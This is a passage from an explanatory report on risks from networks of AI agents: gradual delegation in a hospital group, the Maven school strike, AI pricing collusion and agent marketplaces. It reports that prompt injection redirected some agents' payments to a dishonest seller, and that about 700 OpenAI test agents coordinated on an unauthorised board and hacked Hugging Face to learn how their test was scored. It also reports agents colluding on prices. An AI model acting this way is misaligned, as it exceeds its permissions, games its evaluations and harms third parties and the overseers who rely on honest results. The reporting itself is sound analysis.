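Patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly even if every model in it improved slowly, because a better coordinator might combine skills that had existed separately for years. Tomašev and colleagues would also count a network that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the objectives and hired human experts for narrow jobs or physical work.

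Some of these networks could be group agents, groups that act as a unit with aims or beliefs of their own, as companies do. A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a bank lends only when an applicant has both enough income and sound collateral, and three AI agents assess an application. One thinks the applicant meets both conditions, another thinks only the income is sufficient, and the third thinks only the collateral is sound. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so a group that votes on each condition separately approves the loan, even though two of its members would have refused it. Someone who tested each agent separately could not predict the group's decision without also knowing the voting rule.

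The same difficulty affects any attempt to tell whether patchwork AGI has emerged, since there may be no single system to test and no clear date of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs:

- Networks routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.
- The most complex tasks that the best groups can complete keep getting harder.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
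- Some agents form stable, heavily connected clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

The first sign is the most direct but also the easiest to misread, because an agent that fails alone might succeed with more time, a larger budget or the same tools as the group. A fair test would give the single agent all of these. Clusters are easier to observe, but a busy payment system could form one without being intelligent.

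### Whether one general model would do better

The main objection to the hypothesis is that a single general model may become good enough at everything before any network does. Recent progress supports this. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41% of projects in fields as different as architecture and data analysis. A general agent with search and coding tools could now attempt the whole financial report by itself.

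A single agent would also avoid handoffs. The four agents in the example pass work along four times, counting the final return to the coordinator. If each handoff lost or garbled something important 5% of the time, nearly one report in five would contain such an error. One agent can also lose track of its own work, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

Naam adds evidence that more agents do not readily make a system smarter. He argues that running agents in parallel helps solve many problems faster but brings quickly diminishing gains on harder ones. He also reports that OpenAI increased the text its models processed per researcher 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He acknowledges that the data are limited. His argument applies more directly to a thousand copies of one model than to agents with different skills, since copies tend to have the same weaknesses.

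The cost premise supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. A cheap agent that fills in forms saves money, but if the general model could also fill in forms, the network can't do anything that the general model can't. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even as prices fall, but the saving would have to cover the cost of finding, connecting and checking them.

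The hypothesis is stronger where agents differ in what they can access. A hospital's agent can read patient records, a bank's agent can move money, and a laboratory's agent can operate equipment. Together they could run a medical trial that an outside agent could not, however intelligent it was, because it would lack the permissions. All three could still be copies of the same general model. Such a network would have three principals and abilities that none of its members had alone, but a single flaw in the model could disable all of it.

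## How decisions pass from people to agents

A hospital's agent can read patient records only because someone at the hospital gave it permission. Organisations rarely hand over a whole decision at once. An agent might begin by advising people, then draft their work. Later it might act once they approve, or act first and let them review the results. Finally, it might set its own sub-goals in pursuit of a broader goal.

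### A hospital group hands over purchasing, staffing and budgets

Suppose a group of twelve hospitals introduces an agent to help with purchasing:

| Stage | What the agent does | What managers do | Why the step looks sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends a cheaper supplier of surgical gloves | Choose a supplier and write the order | They can ignore bad advice |
| Drafts | Writes the orders | Correct and send them | Writing orders wastes their time |
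| Acts after approval | Sends each order once a manager clicks "approve" | Approve or reject | They changed only 3 of the last 400 drafts |
| Acts subject to later review | Places orders under $5,000 by itself | Check a sample every Friday | Two wards ran short while orders waited for approval |
| Sets sub-goals | Works out how to cut costs by 5% | Read monthly totals | Only the agent tracks stock at all twelve hospitals |

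The last step changes the most, although it may need no new software. Managers who tell the agent to cut costs by 5% no longer choose how to save the money. The agent might decide to keep two weeks of gloves in stock instead of six, which saves money every month but makes a shortage more likely if a supplier fails.

Because the purchasing agent has done well, the group gives a second agent more responsibility from its first day, letting it draft the nurses' rosters. When a nurse calls in sick at 3 a.m., somebody has to wake a manager to approve the replacement, so the group soon lets the agent fill empty shifts by itself. A year later the agent is moving nurses between hospitals to match the number of operations it expects.

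The finance department needs forecasts of wages and supplies, and two agents now produce the best ones. A third agent combines them into three possible budgets, and the board votes for one. Nobody proposes that an agent should set the budget, and the board still has the final say, but it chooses among options that agents prepared from forecasts nobody on the staff could reproduce.

The managers had a good reason for each step, but they compared each new arrangement only with the previous one. Nothing prompted them to compare the final arrangement with the original.

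### Why approval can become a formality

Suppose the group's agents take 2,000 actions a day and a proper check of each action takes two minutes. Checking them all would take about 67 hours of human work a day. That is full-time work for more than eight people, and paying them would use up much of the money the agents save. One person working an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds to check each action.

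The reviewer could instead check 240 actions properly and let the rest through. If 1% of the actions are wrong, the agents make 20 mistakes a day, and a random sample of 240 will contain only two or three of them.

It would be better to check only the actions that matter most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface, which other firms use to run agents on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the hospital group would have 16 irreversible actions a day, which one person could check in about half an hour.

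The true share at a hospital could be much higher, since nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were software engineering. Somebody also has to identify the irreversible actions before they happen. A long series of reversible actions can also have an irreversible result. The group can cancel any single order for gloves, but if it has run down its stock for three months, it cannot undo that on the day of an emergency.

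Giving managers more time for each check would help only partly, because a manager who approves an order usually sees the agent's own summary of the alternatives. If the agent overlooked a good supplier, the manager can discover this only by repeating the search.

### How people delegate in practice

Anthropic also studied users of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. New users turned these requests off completely in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

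Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the moment the agent stops.) They were therefore still paying attention, even though they approved fewer actions. Anthropic concludes that new users check each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so experience may not explain all of the difference.

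Programmers have an advantage here, because they can often find out within minutes whether code works. A hospital might not learn for months that its new rosters are exhausting the nurses.

Agents' longest stretches of independent work are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

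On the public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, including 87% of the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of highly complex tasks. People therefore appeared to be less involved in the tasks that are hardest to check. Claude itself made these classifications, and the researchers could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards. The data also predate Claude Fable 5 and cover only one company's models.

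Coding sessions reveal little about decisions that depend on a person's values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such decisions in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to Claude, or hand over personal decisions and actions. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

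The grades ran from none to severe. For personal decisions, asking "should I send this now?" but keeping control counted as mild, regularly handing over significant decisions as moderate, and doing so across many areas of life as severe. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and immediately returned for the next one.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development.

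Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written and said "it wasn't me". They found that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 such cases. They consider their figures a lower bound, because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

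Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that worried the researchers. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore encourage people to hand over more decisions. However, the study covers chats with individuals, so its rates do not show how much authority organisations have given to agents.

### Hidden information, discretion and loyalty

Hospitals have always delegated decisions to employees and contractors. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses the economics and law of such relationships to analyse AI agents. The first difficulty is that an agent often knows things its principal does not. The hospital group cannot be sure in advance that a general-purpose agent will be good at buying medical supplies, and may struggle to judge its work afterwards. The law requires human agents to tell their principals important facts. It is unclear how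 to apply this duty to AI agents, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what such an agent "knows".

An agent also needs discretion, because no instruction covers everything. "Cut costs by 5%" leaves open whether to drop an expensive local supplier that delivers during emergencies. The law expects human agents to interpret instructions reasonably, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that the agents ask more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code already asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But each question takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

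Loyalty is a problem with human agents mainly because they have interests of their own. A purchasing manager might favour a supplier who offers gifts. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests. Even without such interests, an agent can serve somebody other than the user. It could pass the user's confidential information to its developer for training new models. If the developer of the hospital's purchasing agent earned commission from a glove manufacturer, the agent might favour that manufacturer without gaining anything itself.

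All three problems get worse when agents appoint other agents. The purchasing agent might use a second agent to negotiate prices, and the hospital group would know even less about that one. Kolt asks whether the second agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal, and whose interests it should put first if they conflict.

Employers can manage people with bonuses and the threat of dismissal because people care about money and their careers. AI agents do not care about these things by default, so the same incentives would not work on them. A developer could try to make them care, but an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. This is a problem for the proposal by Arbel and colleagues to let groups of agents hold resources that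 a court could confiscate.

Incentives would often address the wrong problem anyway. According to Kolt, human agents typically cause harm because they are disloyal, whereas AI agents often cause it because they handle an unfamiliar task badly. A bonus, for example, would not help an agent that misunderstands a hospital's storage rules.

Supervision is also harder. AI agents can work much faster than people, and organisations often use them because they outperform the people who would have to check them. Other AI systems could check the agents, but they can fail too, and a checker that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the mistakes that model tends to make.

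### Single decisions and accumulated ones

A hospital board that votes to close a maternity ward makes a critical decision at one moment. The minutes record who voted for the closure and why, and anyone who objects has a chance to stop it.

The same ward could also close through many small choices. Births there fall slightly, so the staffing agent moves two midwives to a busier hospital. The purchasing agent stops keeping some specialised equipment in stock. Waiting times rise, more parents go elsewhere, and the agents respond by cutting further. Two years later the ward has too few midwives to operate safely, and the board has no choice but to close it.

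In the first case, the board members are responsible for the closure itself. In the second, nobody chose to close the ward, and each small choice was defensible given the figures at the time. Responsibility then lies mainly with whoever set the agents' goals, decided what they could do without asking, and failed to check where their choices were leading. People can be responsible for these things even if they never saw a roster, but they are harder to identify and may have left by the time the ward closes.

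The board could avoid some of this by deciding in advance which outcomes need a vote, such as a fall of more than a fifth in any ward's staff. It would then review the agents' total effect, which takes far less time than reviewing 2,000 actions a day. But the rule would protect only against outcomes that somebody had thought of.

### The Maven targeting system in the Iran war

A strike on a school in 2026 raised the same questions about responsibility. In its war with Iran, the United States selected targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information from satellites, drones and intercepted signals. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them by importance and help match them with weapons. Commanders then decide whether to strike. American forces hit 1,000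 targets in the first 24 hours.

On that first day, 28 February, a missile strike on a primary school in the town of Minab killed at least 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he did not know exactly how the military had used Claude, but he thought it had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

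Palantir says armed forces are responsible for decisions about targets, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, a summary of a BBC report. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that the company also says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Several accounts attribute the strike mainly to old information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers working from outdated records would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target. A Los Angeles Times investigation, described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share information. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot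 such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review blamed staffing cuts, outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI.

These explanations are compatible. A person who approves a target can correct the software's mistake only with better information or enough time to look for it. Palantir's Chad Wahlquist said that Maven had reduced the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20, according to *Pentagon AI speeds warfare in Iran strikes raising questions of accountability* (2026). Twenty officers working twelve hours each would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. This calculation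 only illustrates what such a reduction could mean, because Wahlquist was not describing how the military staffed the Iran campaign.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created the original Project Maven, doubts that faster targeting leads to better decisions. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a workshop in June. Former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people using them might be unable to keep up.

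Formally, the strike was a single decision by whoever approved it. But an official said, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, that its causes went back years and involved many layers of possible mistakes. Amodei and Palantir may therefore both be right that people made the final decision, but that does not settle who was responsible for the old records, the missing staff or the pace of the strikes. It is also unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school, because the analyst's warning had gone unnoticed long before the war.

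### Why delegation is hard to reverse

If the hospital group became dissatisfied with its purchasing agent, it could in principle return the work to people, but its experienced buyers would have left and the remaining managers might never have negotiated a contract. Losing a skill matters when people need it to judge the agent's work or to manage without the agent. Some losses do not matter, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation.

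The group would also have given up its alternatives to the agent. It might have cancelled its old purchasing software and lost touch with local suppliers, some of which closed when the agent stopped ordering from them. Even if the group could switch off the agent in an afternoon, rebuilding these arrangements could take years.

By then, other systems would depend on the agent. The staffing agent would use its delivery dates, the finance department would use its forecasts, and the suppliers' own agents might deal only with other agents. The American military had a similar problem with Claude. Hours before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it after a dispute with Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reports that Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months. The plan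 was only to switch to another AI system. Returning the work to people would probably take longer, especially if most of the targeting staff had gone.

Competitors add to the pressure. If rival hospital groups have cut administrative costs by delegating more to agents, insurers may expect every group to charge less. A group that rehired its buyers would then have to find the money elsewhere. A group could preserve its ability to buy supplies without the agent by having staff do so for one week every quarter. But it would be paying to maintain skills it hoped never to need, and rivals that skipped this practice would have lower costs.

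### RAND's estimate of the growth incentive

Whole economies could face similar pressure. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI agents can also replace them. In simplified notation, the model calculates output as follows:

Tool World: output = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

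Agent World: output = K^α × (A × (H + ω × N))^(1 − α)

*K* is the stock of buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of *ω* people, where *ω* is between 1 and 10. The constant *α*, set at 0.35, determines how much output depends on capital. In Tool World, the number of workers grows only as fast as the population. In Agent World, firms can add workers by buying more computers, and agents also speed up research, which raises *A*.

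Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. On average, output grew by 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. The report's table of results puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at 3.55 times the size of Tool World's, though other pages give three, 3.6 or "nearly four" times.

These numbers seem inconsistent, because two economies that grew steadily at the average rates would differ much less after 20 years:

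(1.058 ÷ 1.020)^20 ≈ 2.1

The larger figure averages the results of all 1,000 simulations, and a few with explosive growth pull it up. Suppose there were only two simulations, both with 2% annual growth in Tool World. Agent World also grows by 2% a year in the first but by 9.6% in the second, so the average difference is again 3.8 points. But Agent World ends up the same size as Tool World in the first simulation and 4.2 times as large in the second, which gives an average of 2.6.

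The median difference in growth was 2.6 percentage points a year, which makes Agent World about 1.7 times as large as Tool World after 20 years. This figure describes a typical simulation better than "nearly four" does. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grew slightly faster because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

Even a 1.7-fold difference would be a strong incentive, but the model leaves out many factors that could reduce it. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that they can fully replace people, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political resistance. He also points out that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, since Tool World is by definition limited by its population. The results are therefore closer to an upper bound on the benefits of autonomous agents than to a forecast.

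A hospital group deciding whether to delegate decisions to AI agents would compare its own savings with its own risks, but other people would bear part of the harm if the agents failed. The group could therefore have a strong incentive to delegate even when doing so was bad for society.

The model also implies that partial delegation brings little benefit. Economies where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers grew only slightly faster than Tool World, while those with at least 90% grew far faster by 2045. If this is right, a country that delegates cautiously will gain little and may be tempted to go further.

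But Sytsma also calculates that the advantages of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's annual output in 2025 to outweigh the lost growth. The figure depends on how averse people are to risk. The loss is modest if autonomous agents carry even a small risk of permanent catastrophe, although the calculation ignores any growth lost after 2045.

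## What agents do when they deal with each other

If a hospital group buys its supplies through an agent, its suppliers have good reason to sell through agents too. The price of gloves then depends on how the two sides' agents interact, which neither side can learn by testing only its own agent. Most research on such interactions uses simulated markets. Evidence from real markets mainly concerns older pricing and trading software, which is much simpler than an agent built on a language model.

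### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents can fail.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

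Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Suppose the AI agents that buy supplies for two hospital groups predict a shortage of gloves. Each orders three months' supply to protect its own hospitals, and the orders cause the shortage. Both groups pay more than they would have if both agents had ordered as usual.

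Collusion is cooperation among agents that ought to compete. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that profit margins on petrol in Germany rose when both stations in a local two-station market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Testing each agent separately could easily miss all three problems. Each driving model correctly followed the rules it had learned. Each purchasing agent did what its principal wanted, so even intent-aligned agents can end up in conflict. A pricing agent that avoids price wars may simply look profitable.

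Developers could test agents together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If four sellers each choose one of four models, there are 35 possible mixes, and with ten models there are 715.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. Their driving experiment used GPT-3.5, so its failure rate is a poor guide to current agents. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents improve, because in those cases the agents' goals work against the outcome people want.

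### Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market in which each customer and business had its own agent. In the larger version, 100 customers dealt with 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent might be asked to order crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It would then search a directory, exchange messages with restaurants, receive offers and pay for one.

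The researchers measured how much each customer gained:

customer's gain = value of a suitable order − price paid

They set the value at twice the average price of the items, and at zero if anything was missing. If the meal usually cost $20, a customer who got everything for $15 gained $25. A customer who paid $15 at a restaurant without live music lost $15.

The leading models in the tests were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The tests also included several smaller open models. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the highest possible total gain.

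Agents did worse when an ordinary search returned more results. As the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini contacted all of them but did not choose better.

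The agents also strongly favoured whichever business replied first. They accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but it was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%) in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors.

This habit may explain why more choice did harm. An agent that writes to many unsuitable restaurants is more likely to receive its first offer from one of them. The habit would also give sellers a reason to spend money on replying faster instead of on better food or lower prices. A marketplace might reduce the problem by holding offers and delivering them together. The best models showed little preference for businesses listed first in the search results, which suggests they could compare options when they saw them all at once.

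In another set of tests, some businesses lied in their descriptions, claiming false awards, inventing reviews or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the agent in text it reads. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

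Developers have since replaced the leading models used in these experiments, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The results also varied so much between models that they are better evidence about those models than about AI agents in general.

### Anthropic's Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a smaller market with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and made deals on the office messaging system for a week, without consulting them again.

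Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus versions. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

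Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of 12% to 13% on an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller, but $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction.

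Participants apparently did not notice the disadvantage. In a survey taken after they saw the results of all four markets, they rated the deals on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so this comparison is too small to show whether people could tell the difference.

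The prices are stronger evidence than the survey, but the participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made both models, and they traded with money they had been given. Anthropic also did not design the market to be especially competitive. Skill at haggling matters less in most shopping, where prices are fixed. Even so, the experiment shows how the inequality that Tomašev and colleagues feared could arise without anyone complaining.

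### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two suppliers sell identical boxes of gloves, which cost them $10 each. Each day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper supplier, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

1. Both suppliers charge $14. Each sells 50 boxes and earns $200 a day.
2. One supplier cuts its price to $13. It sells all 100 boxes and earns $300 that day, while its rival earns nothing.
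3. The rival sees this and cuts its price almost to $10. The first supplier has to follow, and for three days neither earns much.
4. The rival goes back to $14, and the first supplier does the same.

Over these four days, the supplier that cut its price earned about $300. It would have earned $800 by leaving the price alone. Once both suppliers have learned this, neither cuts its price, and customers pay almost $400 a day more than they would under full competition.

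This works only if the suppliers care about future profits and can see each other's prices soon enough to retaliate. It also gets harder with more suppliers. With two, a supplier that cuts its price earns an extra $100 once, and a single day of price war costs it more than that. With four, each supplier earns only $100 a day at $14, so cutting to $13 earns an extra $200, and the price war would have to last three days to make the cut unprofitable.

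Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that software could learn this behaviour without being told to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each action tends to bring. As Lee recounts, two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish price cuts and then return to the high price. Other researchers have questioned this interpretation, because programs that stop experimenting too early can also get stuck at high prices.

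Competition law generally prohibits agreements between sellers, so it is unclear how it applies to programs that never make one.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 in the same kind of market and told it to maximise long-run profit. It also charged high prices, and small changes in the wording of its instructions affected how high they were. As in most of the earlier experiments, every seller used the same system.

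In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ. They used versions of an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-term" agents to maximise it immediately.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-term agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
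| One patient and one short-term agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the glove supplier example. Collusion weakened when one seller cared only about immediate profit or had less information about its rival's prices. It almost disappeared with five sellers. The exception is that three sellers charged more than two, although they took longer to settle on a price.

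Lee varied the developer instead. He set up markets with four sellers and used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each unit cost the sellers 1.00. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist that owned all four firms would have charged 2.05. Lee measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

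collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0% means sellers earned competitive profits, and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist would. When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing from charging high prices, because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and drove customers away.

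Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices, and collusion across all the mixed markets was about as strong as in markets with only one model. Gemini opened with the highest prices and tended to draw the others' prices up, while Claude tended to lower its prices when its rivals did. Collusion weakened most clearly in markets where each seller used a different model.

Gemini also earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets, because they charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. A regulator who fined only the seller that raised prices first could therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

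These results can be reconciled with those of Keppo and colleagues. A short-sighted seller has a reason to cut its price, and a seller with missing data finds it harder to retaliate. Using a different company's model does not necessarily have either effect. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with two equal models. Spreading agents across several models could reduce correlated failure, but it would not necessarily keep markets competitive.

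How a company sets up its agents also affects the prices they choose. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw a full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price in every period. In another set-up, an agent received a summary of past results and chose only every 25 periods. It gave a probability for each possible price, and a program used those probabilities to pick prices at random until the agent's next choice. When two agents with this set-up competed, prices fell towards the competitive level. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions might miss this difference.

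Agents can also reduce competition without fixing a price. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms could each sell two products. Each firm's agent withdrew from the product the other firm could make more cheaply, which left both firms with less competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a related risk, in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' agents. They could, for example, exploit the preference for first offers found in Magentic Marketplace.

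All these language-model results come from simulations. The German petrol study covers real prices, and other researchers have found signs of tacit collusion among automated sellers on Amazon, but both concern older software. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some ticket prices, but Keppo and colleagues noted in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. It is therefore uncertain how much language models raise prices in real markets, where new competitors can enter and customers can refuse to buy.

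### The Hugging Face incident

The sellers in these pricing experiments could not send each other messages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were also meant to work separately found a way to communicate. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat and noticed that other agents were working at the same time.

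METR, an outside evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

The agents developed a division of labour on their own. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also adopted shared terms such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid disrupting each other's work, but some disputes still occurred.

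Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test but would give the group useful information. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. This differs from tacit collusion, in which each seller cooperates because it increases its own profit.

Once the attack had started, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

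The group was large but not always effective. Many of its projects were attempts to get around a check that OpenAI had never built. The agents had inferred from a research paper that the check existed, and the belief spread among them. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring system. METR could not determine how much their coordination had helped them and how much it had distracted them.

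METR's staff had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so some of the figures are estimates. The agents attacked a real company, but they were taking part in a test and all worked for one principal. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without anyone intending it, but it leaves open whether agents working for rival firms would make similar sacrifices for each other.

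### The 2010 Flash Crash

Automated traders can also do damage without any shared plan. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. US regulators traced this Flash Crash partly to a large investor's program for selling futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price on a later date. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price.

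Other programs bought many of these contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. This increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, its sales target would rise from 900 to 4,500, even if there were no new buyers. A five-second pause in trading helped stop the fall.

The selling program followed its rule, and the harm came from its effect on the other programs. Hammond and colleagues therefore list the crash under network effects and destabilising feedback rather than miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

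### Asymmetric understanding

Investigators could explain the Flash Crash partly because the selling program followed a simple rule. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the economist Markus Brunnermeier considers markets where people could not interpret the agents' decisions at all. He presented the paper in August at Jackson Hole, an annual meeting of central bankers and economists.

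Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one party knows something the other does not. The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox is faulty when the buyer does not, but the buyer understands what a faulty gearbox is and can pay a mechanic to check. Brunnermeier defines asymmetric understanding as a situation in which one party can reliably predict the other's responses, while the other systematically misreads the first. An AI agent that has learned from a vast amount of human writing might predict a human trader well, but the trader might lack the concepts to describe how the agent makes decisions.

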